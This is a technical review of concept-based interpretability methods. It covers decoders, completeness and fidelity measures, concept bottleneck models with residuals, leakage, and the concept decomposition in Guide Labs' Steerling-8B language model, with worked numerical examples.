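A probe turns an activation into a score but supplies no way to turn the score back into an activation. For that, the analyst needs a decoder, a function that takes the k scores and returns an estimate of the activation. Let each row of the matrix W be a concept direction, so that the scores are Wz. The linear decoder with the smallest mean squared error comes from a regression of the activations on the scores:

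ẑ = z̄ + Σ_z Wᵀ(W Σ_z Wᵀ)⁻¹ W(z − z̄).

Here z̄ is the average activation and Σ_z is the covariance matrix of all activations, with and without the concepts. The variance left unexplained is

tr(Σ_z) − tr(Σ_z Wᵀ(W Σ_z Wᵀ)⁻¹ W Σ_z),

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, so tr(Σ_z) is the total variance of the activations. For a single direction w, the decoder multiplies the centred score by cov(z, w·z)/var(w·z), the vector that Doumanoglou and colleagues use as a writing direction.

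In the numerical example, the coordinates have variances of 2, 1 and 6, which add up to 9. From the "striped" score z₁ alone, the best linear decoder reconstructs the activation as (z₁, 0.4z₁, 0) and leaves a variance of 6.68 unexplained. Projecting the activation onto the stripe direction gives (z₁, 0, 0) and leaves 7 unexplained. The decoder does better because z₁ and z₂ are correlated, so the variance it explains using "striped" includes some of the variation in grass.

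When "grass" is also on the list, the second score is 0.8z₁ + z₂, and the decoder recovers both coordinates exactly. Any two independent directions in the same plane would allow this. Making the directions for stripes and grass orthogonal therefore does not change how much the pair covers, although it could reverse the sign of a TCAV score.

### Reconstruction, fidelity and completeness

Kůr and colleagues distinguish three errors. Let s(z) be the list of concept scores, D the decoder and g the prediction head. Each error is a root mean square over inputs:

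| Error | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | The activation z and the rebuilt activation D(s(z)) |
| Fidelity error | The output g(z) and the output from the rebuilt activation, g(D(s(z))) |
| Completeness error | The output g(z) and the best prediction of it that any function η can make from s(z) |

Completeness depends only on whether the scores contain the information needed to predict the outputs, so it requires neither the decoder nor the original head. Fidelity also depends on whether the decoder puts that information in a form the head can use.

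The three errors are linked if the head's output cannot change too fast. Suppose there is a number L such that, for any two activations,

‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖.

Take z′ to be the rebuilt activation D(s(z)). For each input, the change in the output is then at most L times the distance between the original and rebuilt activations. Squaring both sides, averaging over the inputs and taking the root gives

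fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

For the other half of the result, note that feeding the scores through the decoder and then the head is one way of predicting the outputs from the scores. The best way cannot be worse than this one, so

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

If the decoder rebuilds every activation exactly, all three errors are zero. With a linear head, the smallest valid L for a single class score is the length of that class's weight vector. For all class scores together, it is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For a head with several layers, the product of the layers' bounds is a valid L, but it is often much larger than necessary.

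The inequality still allows a large reconstruction error with perfect fidelity, because the decoder's errors may be confined to parts of the activation that do not affect the head's output.

Kůr and colleagues measured how loose the bound is in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They extracted 5, 25 or 50 concepts with five discovery methods, including PCA, matrix factorisation and a sparse autoencoder, and computed the errors on held-out images. The fidelity error was 25 to 27% of the bound just before the final layer, and 9 to 11% after the last block, before pooling. The bound is loose partly because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions to which the head responds weakly, while L reflects the most sensitive direction. Before pooling, errors at different image positions also partly cancelled when the network averaged over them. These results held for all five methods, so the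 bound is better suited to guaranteeing that an error is small than to estimating its size.

### From discovered concepts to labelled ones

This result concerns concept discovery, where a method learns the scores and the decoder together. Kůr and colleagues point out that their guarantees do not directly apply to TCAV and similar methods, because these have no decoder. But the proof does not depend on how the scores or the decoder were chosen, so an analyst can add the best linear decoder to a set of labelled probes and compute a reconstruction error, and the inequality will hold for that set too.

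However, there is less reason to expect a small reconstruction error from labelled concepts than from discovered ones, because many discovery methods choose their directions to minimise that error. A classifier for "striped" only has to separate striped images from others, so its direction may account for very little of the variation in the activations. The leading principal components leave the least variance unexplained for any given number of directions, so comparing a labelled set with the same number of components shows how far it falls short of the best possible set.

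A bound on the fidelity error based on a labelled set's reconstruction error will then often be too large to be useful. The analyst can instead compute the fidelity error directly by running the head on the rebuilt activations, which requires no further labels.

### Labelled concepts plus a remainder

A method from 2018 already calculated a remainder for labelled concepts. In Interpretable Basis Decomposition, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, split the weight vector of a class instead of the activation. If the final layer computes the class score w_k · z + b_k, they write

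w_k = a₁q₁ + … + aₙqₙ + r,

where q₁ to qₙ are vectors for labelled concepts, a₁ to aₙ are their coefficients and r is the remainder. Multiplying both sides by an activation splits the class score for that image in the same way. Concept i contributes aᵢ(qᵢ · z), the remainder contributes r · z, and together with the constant b_k they add up to the score exactly.

Zhou and colleagues took their concepts from the objects and parts in the Broden dataset. They dropped those with fewer than ten images, which left 660, and got a vector for each by training a logistic classifier on the activations at individual image positions. To choose concepts for a class, they started with none and repeatedly added the one that shrank the remainder most. They kept every coefficient positive because people find it harder to interpret the absence of a concept as evidence.

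For one image of a topiary garden, the concept "hedge" supplied 21% of the evidence. Six others, "palm", "tail", "brush", "sculpture", "sheep" and "flower", supplied between 3 and 8% each, and the remainder was 46%. For an image of a living room, "wall" supplied 25%, "sofa" 9% and "table" 6%, and the remainder was 40%. "Sheep" and "tail" are odd evidence for a garden. They might reflect hedges clipped into animal shapes, or the concept vectors might include textures or outlines shared with hedges.

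The remainder partly reflects the rules for choosing concepts. The last layer of ResNet18, one of the networks in the study, has 512 dimensions, so least squares with 660 concept vectors and no restrictions could probably fit almost any class weight with hardly any remainder. Other concepts in Broden might therefore have accounted for the missing 46%, but the resulting combination would contain hundreds of terms, many of them negative, and would be too complex to interpret.

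The individual shares also depend on the type of vector, as the numerical example shows. The class weight is (1, 2, 2). With the best reading vectors for the two concepts, (1, −0.8, 0) for "striped" and (0, 1, 0) for "grass", the decomposition is

(1, 2, 2) = 1 × (1, −0.8, 0) + 2.8 × (0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 2).

For a photograph with the activation (1.5, 1, 2), stripes contribute 0.7, grass 2.8 and the remainder 4, which add up to the class score of 7.5. If the mean differences (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 1, 0) were used instead, the remainder would still be 4, but the coefficients would be −0.6 and 2, so stripes would count against the class. Separating normals gave the wrong sign for sensitivity, but they are the better choice here because the class weight is also a vector for reading activations. Zhou and colleagues' use of classifier weights is therefore appropriate, though their classifiers handle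 one concept at a time and may not be ideal reading vectors.

A unique split also requires the vectors to be independent. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) rebuilds the method as an extra layer in the network and explicitly assumes that they are independent.

Concept contributions can add up to the wrong prediction if the analyst leaves out the remainder. In the photograph, stripes and grass together give 3.5 instead of 7.5. Kůr and colleagues prove this in general for linear heads and decoders, where three common ways of assigning contributions (adding a concept, removing it, or multiplying its score by the gradient) give identical results. The contributions sum exactly to the output from the rebuilt activation, which differs from the original output by the fidelity error.

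### Completeness as recovered accuracy

A model can also keep most of its accuracy when only the concept scores are available. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, base their completeness score on this. They train a decoder to turn the scores into activations, pass these through the original prediction head, and measure the accuracy of the result:

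completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (accuracy of the model − chance).

A completeness score of 0 means the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means they preserve all of the network's accuracy. For example, one of the paper's networks is 90% accurate on 50 kinds of animal, where guessing is about 2% accurate. If predictions from the concept scores were 68% accurate, completeness would be (68 − 2)/(90 − 2) = 0.75.

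Yeh and colleagues use a small neural network with 500 hidden units as the decoder and leave the head unchanged. This reduces the compute needed for training and keeps the score specific to the model under study, since a new head might solve the task differently.

Their main argument for such a score is that concepts with high TCAV scores can still be insufficient together to predict the model's output. In an extreme example, the input consists of m independent concepts, each present half of the time, and the model outputs 1 if an odd number of them are present (the XOR function). Knowing all the concepts is enough to predict the output perfectly, so completeness is 1. If one is unknown, the prediction is no better than a guess, because that concept decides whether the total is odd or even. A set of 99 out of 100 concepts therefore has a completeness of 0.

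The XOR example shows that coverage need not grow steadily as the list of concepts gets longer. A low score may mean that the list contains nothing relevant, or that it lacks one concept without which the others add nothing to the score. Testing concepts one at a time can't distinguish these cases, because each concept on its own has a completeness of 0. TCAV may also miss the concepts, since adding one to the inputs raises the output for half of them and lowers it for the other half.

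Yeh and colleagues divide the credit among concepts using Shapley values, a standard game theory method for sharing a joint result among players. A concept's Shapley value is the average amount it raises completeness when added, taken over every possible order of adding the concepts. In the XOR example with ten concepts, each concept raises completeness from 0 to 1 only when it is added last, which happens in a tenth of the orders, so each gets 0.1.

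Accuracy compares predictions with the true labels, not with the model's own outputs. If a model and its reconstruction are both 90% accurate but make their mistakes on different images, they disagree on 20% of images despite a completeness of 1. The fidelity and completeness errors avoid this problem because they compare the two sets of outputs directly.

In a later review, Yeh and colleagues recommend using the completeness score for labelled concepts too. Users would label the concepts that interest them, compute the score, and label more concepts if it is too low. Users cannot tell from the score which concepts to add, so they still have to guess or use a discovery method.

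### Completeness from the class weights

With a linear head, it is possible to measure completeness without training a decoder. The method of Vielhaben and colleagues, multi-dimensional concept discovery, represents each concept by a subspace, which it finds by clustering activations. It then splits the class weight vector w into a part that lies in the span of all the concepts and a part w⊥ perpendicular to it. The completeness score for the class is

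η = 1 − ‖w⊥‖² / ‖w‖².

The method treats the part perpendicular to the span of the concepts as one more concept, the orthogonal complement, so the contributions always add up to the class score minus its constant term. The method discovers its concepts, but the formula works just as well with the span of labelled directions.

Vielhaben and colleagues usually added concepts until η reached 0.5, the point at which the covered and uncovered parts of the class weight are equally long. This threshold makes methods comparable, but it has no special meaning.

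In their example, a version of ResNet-50 recognised a police van in a photograph. The discovered concepts corresponded roughly to windows and livery, livery alone, blue lights, buildings and tyres, and the complement mainly covered the background. The two concepts for windows and livery supplied most of the evidence, and only the complement counted against the class. The named concepts therefore explain this decision well, even though half of the squared class weight lies outside them (η = 0.5). In another photograph, the complement could contribute much more.

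In the same network, over ten classes, the method needed an average of 4.8 subspaces to reach a score of 0.5, while PCA needed 146.7 single directions. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that subspaces give much more concise explanations, which is true of the number of items a person has to look at. However, each subspace had about 44 dimensions on average, or roughly 210 in total, so PCA reached the same score with fewer dimensions. The method has fewer items because it groups many directions into each subspace, and this helps only if the directions in each group belong together.

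Rotating the subspaces until they were orthogonal kept the span the same, so the number needed did not change. However, the explanation changed because only one concept then contributed noticeably.

Coverage also varied greatly between networks. With five concepts for the class "beach wagon", η was 0.89 in a standard ResNet-50, 0.84 in a Swin transformer and 0.49 in a ResNet-50 trained with an improved procedure. The improved ResNet-50 had a lower average η over the ten classes with 30 concepts than the standard one had with three. A list of concepts that covers one network's latent space well may therefore cover another's badly, even if both networks have the same architecture and recognise the same classes.

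### Coverage in the numerical example

In the numerical example, "striped" and "grass" together capture z₁ and z₂ but nothing of z₃, the object's size. The share they cover depends on the measure:

| Measure | Total | Covered by "striped" and "grass" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations | 9 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Squared length of the class weight | 9 | 5 | 5/9 |
| Variance of the class score | 33.2 | 9.2 | 28% |

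The variance of the class score depends both on how much each coordinate varies, which the activation variance measures, and on how strongly the head uses it, which the squared class weight measures. Size has two thirds of the activation variance and four ninths of the squared weight, so it accounts for 72% of the variance of the class score. The pair would pass the 0.5 threshold for η while missing most of the variation in the class score between images.

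The first two measures also depend on the units of the coordinates. Suppose the network represented size on a scale ten times larger and gave it a tenth of the weight. All class scores would stay the same, but the pair would cover 0.5% of the activation variance and 99% of the squared class weight. The pair's share of the variance of the class score would still be 28%. This last share is the most informative of the three for explaining a model's outputs.

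The decoder misses only z₃, so the reconstruction error is √6 ≈ 2.45. The head multiplies z₃ by 2, which gives a fidelity error of 2 × 2.45 = 4.90. The class weight has length 3, so the bound is 3 × 2.45 = 7.35. The fidelity error is two thirds of the bound because the cosine between the missing direction and the class weight is 2/3. The completeness error is also 4.90, because size is independent of the other two coordinates and their scores give a decoder no information about it.

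Three other sets of directions show how the measures can disagree:

| Directions | Activation variance | Squared class weight | Class score variance | Fidelity error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Striped" | 26% | 11% | 20% | 5.17 | 7.75 |
| "Striped" and "grass" | 33% | 56% | 28% | 4.90 | 7.35 |
| First two principal components | 94% | 82% | 97% | 0.94 | 2.24 |
| The class weight itself | 55% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 6.03 |

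The first and third columns of shares use the best linear decoder. "Striped" explains 20% of the variance of the class score on its own, mostly because its score helps predict grass. Adding "grass" therefore raises the share by only 8 percentage points. An analyst who added the concepts in the opposite order would attribute more of the variance to "grass".

### Random directions and flexible decoders

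Random directions can also cover part of the latent space, so a completeness score means little without a baseline. On average, k random directions in a space with d dimensions capture k/d of the squared class weight. In the numerical example, two random directions would capture two thirds, more than the 5/9 captured by stripes and grass. In the police van network, the subspaces span roughly 210 of the 2,048 dimensions, so random directions would give an η of about 0.1, much lower than the discovered concepts achieved. An analyst with a set of labelled concepts can make the same comparison using an equal number of random directions.

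The baseline is especially important for scores that involve a trained decoder. Yeh and colleagues observe in their review that even the scores along a random direction contain information that helps predict the output. With enough random directions, a decoder can reconstruct much of the activation even if none of the directions is meaningful.

A single direction can give zero completeness error on a finite dataset if every image has a different score along it. The definition of completeness error allows any function of the scores, including a lookup table that matches each score to the correct output. Such a table would be useless for new images, so the decoder should be tested on images that weren't used to fit it. When Kůr and colleagues trained more flexible heads and tested them this way, the heads reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9% for the discovered sets they examined.

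A subtler problem is leakage, where a concept's score also contains information about other things. Because the score is a real number rather than a yes or no, the "striped" score can vary slightly even among images with no visible stripes. These differences may reflect lighting or the type of animal, and a decoder can use them, more easily when it receives more scores. Yeh and colleagues compute a score for each concept at each image position, so ten concepts in a layer with 7 × 7 positions give the decoder 490 scores.

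The review cites evidence that information still leaks through concept scores after whitening removes the correlations between them, because uncorrelated scores can still depend on each other nonlinearly. One proposed remedy is to minimise the mutual information between the scores, which also captures nonlinear dependence.

Replacing the scores with the labels gives a rough estimate of the leakage. In the numerical example, the true values of stripes and grass explain 26.6% of the variance of the class score, compared with 27.7% for the scores along their directions. The small difference comes from a part of z₁ unrelated to either concept. In a real network, a large drop would suggest that much of the apparent coverage comes from leakage. It could also mean that yes-or-no labels are too crude, for instance because the network distinguishes faint stripes from bold ones.

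These objections affect some measures more than others. The share of the squared class weight uses no trained decoder, so a decoder cannot inflate it, but it ignores how much the activations vary. Accuracy is the easiest to inflate, because the decoder only has to rank the right class first. For a linear head, the variance in the class score that a linear decoder explains on new images is a reasonable compromise.

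### Complete sets without a clear meaning

A set of directions can be complete without explaining anything. The class weight in the last table recovers the class score perfectly, but calling it a concept would only rename the class. The individual units of a layer are also a complete set, regardless of what they respond to. A concept bottleneck model whose head receives only concept scores has a completeness error of zero by construction, even if some of its units don't match their labels.

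Discovered concepts often explain more than in these cases but still fall short of a clear explanation. In a film review classifier, Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97. Two mostly matched negative phrases (one had words such as "worst" and "awful"), and two mostly matched positive phrases (one had words such as "excellent" and "wonderful"). The classifier only has to tell good reviews from bad ones, so a few directions that track sentiment could be enough for a high score. The score does not show how the network handles irony or negated compliments.

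According to Yeh and colleagues, if concepts that make no sense to people have a high completeness score, the network may rely on something hard to explain. The method may also have mixed together several ordinary concepts. In the numerical example, the first two principal components explain 97% of the variance of the class score, but the second is a blend of stripes and grass.

Entanglement can also inflate the coverage of a labelled set. If the "striped" examples show more grass than the reference set, the direction can cover more of the class score than a pure stripe direction would. Kůr and colleagues say the meaning of concepts needs separate evaluation. For labelled sets, that includes checking the directions on new images where the concepts occur separately before treating an increase in coverage as a better explanation.

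## What is done with the uncovered part

A model that predicts from labelled concepts alone loses any information the concepts leave out. In the numerical example, the scores for "striped" and "grass" explain only 28% of the variance of the class score. Adding the remainder as an extra input restores the accuracy, but the model may then bypass the concepts. Some newer methods therefore train the remainder to contain only information the concepts lack, but it is hard to check whether they succeed.

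### Predicting from concepts alone

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. A concept predictor turns the input into one score per labelled concept, and a class predictor receives only these scores. Training minimises

class loss + λ × concept loss,

where the concept loss compares the scores with the labels and λ sets its weight. Sinha and Zhang repeat an example from the original paper, in which the model grades a joint disease from knee X-rays using concepts such as joint space and bone spurs. If the model misses a bone spur, a doctor can correct that score, and the class predictor then computes a new grade. Correcting the score of a separate probe would have no such effect, because the network doesn't use it.

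The accuracy of such a model depends on its list of concepts. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, used photographs of 200 bird species with 112 labelled attributes and of 50 kinds of animal with 85. They then shortened the lists to 22 and 9:

| Class predictor's input | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
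|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Predicted concepts (yes or no) | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Correct concept labels | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

With the full lists, the bottleneck barely reduces accuracy, but these lists are unusually favourable because the correct labels are enough to identify every class. With the short lists, accuracy is 17 points lower than the ordinary network's for birds and 24 points lower for animals.

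The last row helps explain the drop. For the animals, even correct labels for the nine concepts allow only 76.2%, so nine are too few. For the birds, correct labels for the 22 remaining concepts would allow 84.9%, so much of the loss comes from concepts the model predicted wrongly. With 112 attributes, the other attributes can partly make up for such mistakes.

### Adding a residual predictor

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou's post-hoc concept bottleneck models (2023) start from an already trained network. The method projects the network's activations onto concept activation vectors and trains a simple class predictor on the results. The vectors can come from a separate, smaller set of labelled examples, so not all the training data needs concept labels.

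A hybrid version adds a residual predictor, which receives the original activation z. Its output is added to the prediction from the concepts:

class score = (prediction from concept scores) + (prediction from z).

In the numerical example, the class score is z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃. Ideally, the concepts "striped" and "grass" would supply z₁ + 2z₂, and the residual predictor would supply only 2z₃, the object's size. But the residual predictor also receives z₁ and z₂, so the same score can be divided in countless other ways:

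a(z₁ + 2z₂) + [(1 − a)(z₁ + 2z₂) + 2z₃].

The total and the accuracy are the same for every value of a, but a changes what happens when someone corrects a concept. Suppose the model has missed the stripes in a photograph, and a user raises z₁ by 2 in the concept part. The class score should rise by 2, but it rises by only 2a, because the residual part still contains the old value. If a is 0.1, the correction has a tenth of the proper effect.

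### Leakage

This is leakage through the remainder, where information about a labelled concept bypasses the concept scores. Extra information in the concept scores themselves also spoils corrections. If the class predictor distinguishes zebras from tigers by slight differences in their "striped" scores, setting both scores to 1 removes that distinction without correcting anything about the stripes.

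According to Sinha and Zhang, Mahinpei and colleagues identified the problem in 2021. They found considerable leakage when a model learned its concepts and its task together, even if the concepts were uncorrelated. One explanation is that the bottleneck is too small to hold everything the task requires, so the concept scores encode additional information. Proposed remedies include adding unlabelled units to the bottleneck or giving the class predictor access to the image. Both reduce the need for the concept scores to carry this extra information, but they also let the class predictor use information that the concepts don't cover.

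Not all researchers consider leakage a fault. Marcou and colleagues cite a distinction that Espinosa Zarlenga drew in 2026 between harmful leakage and benign leakage, which preserves useful information without making corrections less effective. Concept embedding models (CEMs), for instance, represent each concept by a vector instead of one number, which leaves room for other information. Judging leakage by its effect on corrections is reasonable for a model that people want to correct. It is less suitable for an explanation, because a vector labelled "striped" may affect the prediction through something other than stripes.

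### Giving each concept its own dimensions

Another approach rearranges the latent space without discarding anything. In *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) leave the original network unchanged and train an extra network that converts each activation into blocks of numbers. Each labelled concept has its own block, and a residual block holds everything else. The conversion is invertible, so the exact activation can be recovered from the blocks.

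The training examples are pairs of images that share a concept, such as two objects of the same colour. Training makes the block for that concept similar in the two images and treats the other blocks as unrelated. To change the concept, an analyst edits its block, converts the blocks back into an activation and runs the prediction head.

A linear version for the numerical example would be

(z₁, z₂, z₃) → (z₁ − 0.8z₂, z₂, z₃),

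with one block each for stripes and grass and a residual block for size. The first block reads stripes with the best separating normal, (1, −0.8, 0). Raising this block by 2 and converting back moves the activation by (2, 0, 0), which is the true effect of adding stripes. A single invertible map thus supplies the right direction for reading a concept and the right one for changing it.

The map is invertible, so the reconstruction error is always zero, whatever the blocks contain. A badly trained map could leave information about stripes in the residual block and still recover every activation exactly. An analyst therefore has to test the blocks separately, for example by checking whether a probe can detect stripes from the residual block.

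### Letting a correction reach the residual

Most models with a residual leave it unchanged when someone corrects a concept, but Res-SCBM, a model by Marcou and colleagues, updates it. For each image, Res-SCBM predicts an average value for every concept and residual variable, and a covariance matrix that describes how they vary together. It treats these values as normally distributed, converts them to probabilities, draws a yes or no for each, and passes the results to a linear class predictor.

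When a user corrects the concepts, the expected values of the residual variables become

μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c).

Here μ_c and μ_r are the predicted averages for the concepts and the residual, z_c holds the corrected concept values, Σ_cc is the covariance matrix of the concepts, and Σ_rc is the matrix of covariances between the residual and the concepts. Suppose the predicted value for "striped" is −1 with variance 1, and its covariance with a residual variable is 0.5. Correcting "striped" to 2 raises it by 3, so the residual variable rises by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If the covariance were zero, the residual variable would not change.

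Marcou and colleagues also add a training loss that discourages the model from ignoring corrections. It replaces all predicted concepts with the correct labels, updates the residual accordingly and penalises wrong class predictions. They compared the model with a CEM and with an SCBM, which models the covariances between concepts but has no residual. These are the accuracies before any correction, with 20 residual variables:

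| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCBM, no residual | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| CEM | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Res-SCBM without the extra loss | 70.9% | 64.4% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Res-SCBM | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |

The residual adds 19 points for birds and 23 for animals when the concept list is short, but makes little difference when the list is complete. On the short bird list, Res-SCBM beats the ordinary network, which scored 64.8%. This lead may mean little, because the ordinary network scored 68.6% in the version with the full list, although it uses no concepts and the length of the list should not affect it.

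Corrections also worked in Res-SCBM, whose accuracy exceeded 90% when all 22 bird concepts were corrected. A linear classifier given only the correct concept labels reached 84.9%, so the residual was contributing information that the labels lack. Res-SCBM was more accurate than the CEM when users corrected only a few concepts, but the CEM was slightly more accurate when they corrected all of them.

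In a test with 500 residual variables, the model trained without the extra loss made little use of its concepts, so correcting the bird concepts hardly changed its accuracy. With the loss, corrections helped about as much as they did with 20 variables. Both versions predicted the concepts about equally well, so a good concept score did not show whether the class predictor used the concepts.

These results are better evidence that the extra loss helps than that updating the residual helps, since both versions of the model update the residual. Marcou and colleagues acknowledge that the learned covariances may be too small for a correction to change the residual much. Some interference also remained, since correcting every concept on the full animal list still left Res-SCBM below the 100% possible from the labels alone.

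### A concept library for a language model

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs, applies the same idea on a much larger scale. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how Guide Labs trained it with over 33,000 labelled concepts. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. All the results below are Guide Labs' own.

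No existing collection of concepts was broad enough for this, so the team built one, called Atlas. They divided 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and had another language model tag each chunk with its topics, purpose and style, which produced about 14 million different tags. The team grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, removed about 17,000 incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest and merged near-duplicates. With some additional labels, such as those for tone, Atlas has 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then assigned these concepts to about 11 billion chunks of training text.

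People checked only a small part of the library. For 100 concepts, annotators judged whether the words most strongly associated with each one formed a recognisable concept. They said yes in 55% of responses and called the words incoherent in 17%. In a second test, annotators rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 concepts. The Atlas names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.08 to 2.72 for names of similar but different concepts. The Atlas names are therefore about as good as human ones, but some of the concepts they name are unclear.

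The labels on the training text are less reliable. When the labelling model assigned concepts to chunks it had not seen in training, another language model rated the concepts' relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average. Atlas, like any list a language model generates, is also limited to concepts that people have written about.

### How Steerling splits a prediction

Just before its output layer, Steerling divides the activation h into three parts:

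h = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂, is the sum of the labelled concepts' vectors, each weighted by a strength kᵢ between 0 and 1 that a component called the known head assigns. The unknown head computes the second part, û, which is a similar sum over about 101,000 unlabelled features. The residual, ε = h − k̂ − û, is what remains.

The output layer is linear, so the score of each possible output token, called its logit, splits in the same way. If W_y is the output layer's weight vector for token y, then

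logit of y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y.

The first term is the sum of the concepts' contributions, kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y), where Kᵢ is the vector of concept i. In the final version, at most 32 labelled concepts and 128 unlabelled features are active for each token, so the number of named contributions stays within the limit of 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend.

Besides the usual loss for predicting tokens, training uses three losses to give the parts their intended roles:

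- The concept loss compares the known head's output with the Atlas labels. The labels apply to whole chunks, so the loss uses the probability that the concept occurs in at least one masked token, 1 − Π(1 − kᵢ). If three tokens each have a strength of 0.5, this is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875.
- The reconstruction loss trains the unknown head to reproduce what remains of h after subtracting the vectors of the correct concepts.
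- The independence loss penalises covariance between k̂ and û, so that the unknown head does not duplicate the labelled concepts.

The team also tried to limit leakage. Early in training, they often replaced the model's concept predictions with the correct labels, which gave it less opportunity to encode other information in the scores. They also randomly set 10% of the residual to zero, and later 30%, to reduce the model's reliance on it.

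### How much the named concepts contribute

Madsen and colleagues measure the contribution of the concept module, the known and unknown heads together, as

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|).

This share was 85.1% after the main training, 87.6% after a further stage and 89.3% after training on instructions, which leaves about 11% for the residual in the final model. The measure does not separate labelled concepts from unlabelled features within the other 89%, so a model could score 100% without using its labelled concepts.

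Taking absolute values can also make the residual look less important than it is. If the concept module contributes 5 and −4.5 and the residual contributes 0.5, the logit is 1. The concept module's share under this measure is 95%, although the residual accounts for half of the logit.

The residual seems to matter more than its small share suggests. Removing it from 1-billion-parameter models raised the measure to 100% by definition, but also made the models so much less capable that the team kept the residual.

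The other measures give a mixed picture:

| Measure | Main training | Further training | After instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Match between concept names and promoted tokens (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

A low concept loss is easy to achieve here because almost all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk. In the test of the labelling model, chunks had about eight concepts each. At that rate, assigning every concept the same tiny probability would give a loss of about 0.0023. The independence loss rose sharply in the last stage, so the labelled and unlabelled parts overlapped more in the final model than before. The unlabelled features are therefore more likely to also carry information about named concepts.

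Steering tests more directly whether the named concepts affect the output. After the main training, the team added concept vectors to the activations and had a language model rate the resulting texts from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. Roughly a third of the concepts, less common ones, never became active, however strongly the team added their vectors. Further training that included practice with added vectors raised the concept score from 1.07 to 1.25 and the quality score from 0.97 to 1.06. The combined score rose from 1.02 to 1.15, close to the 1.16 that naming the concept in the prompt had achieved before this further training.

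### The cost in capability

Madsen and colleagues report that the concept module causes only a small, fixed change in how performance improves with computing power. They compared diffusion models and ordinary next-token models with and without the module. In both types, the loss fell faster with more computing power when the module was present. They attribute this to a handicap in the smallest models, where the module takes up most of the parameters. It accounts for about 89% of them in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone, compared with 4% in Steerling.

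This explanation is plausible, but it makes it hard to estimate how much the module reduces performance at Steerling's size. The largest models in the comparison used about 1/250 as much computing power as Steerling. At 8 billion parameters, the team compared Steerling with other developers' models, not with a copy trained without the module.

Before instruction training, Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six older open models of similar size averaged 57.8%, with scores from 48.2% to 67.3%. After instruction training, Steerling averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, against 45.4% for five such models. The other models were trained on different data with 2 to 16 times more compute, so the gap cannot be attributed to the concept module alone. The results show that a model with such a module can be useful, but they don't establish that the module reduces performance only slightly.

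### Whether an exact split is an explanation

An exact split is less misleading than a list of concepts alone because it shows how much of the score the named concepts leave unexplained. Steerling's unlabelled features also have fixed vectors, so people can examine and name them later, as they do with sparse autoencoder features.

However, exactness alone proves little. Steerling's residual is defined as whatever remains after subtracting the other parts, so the three parts would add up to h even if the concept vectors were random. Interventions can be equally misleading. Raising a concept's strength changes the output only if the residual keeps its old value, because recomputing the residual from the same h would exactly cancel the change. Madsen and colleagues recognise that a split can be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous" and designed their losses to prevent this. For steering,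 they add concept vectors in earlier layers, which also avoids the cancellation.

An exact split therefore explains a prediction only as far as its named part does. The names must be accurate, the named part must be large enough to matter, and changing a concept must change the output as its contribution predicts. Res-SCBM meets the last condition fairly well on small image datasets. Steerling's steering results are encouraging, but it is unclear how much of the "89% from concepts" comes from labelled concepts, so the figure doesn't show that 89% of a prediction is explained. Reporting the labelled share separately would help, as would measuring how well the model predicts text when its unlabelled features and residual are replaced by their averages.
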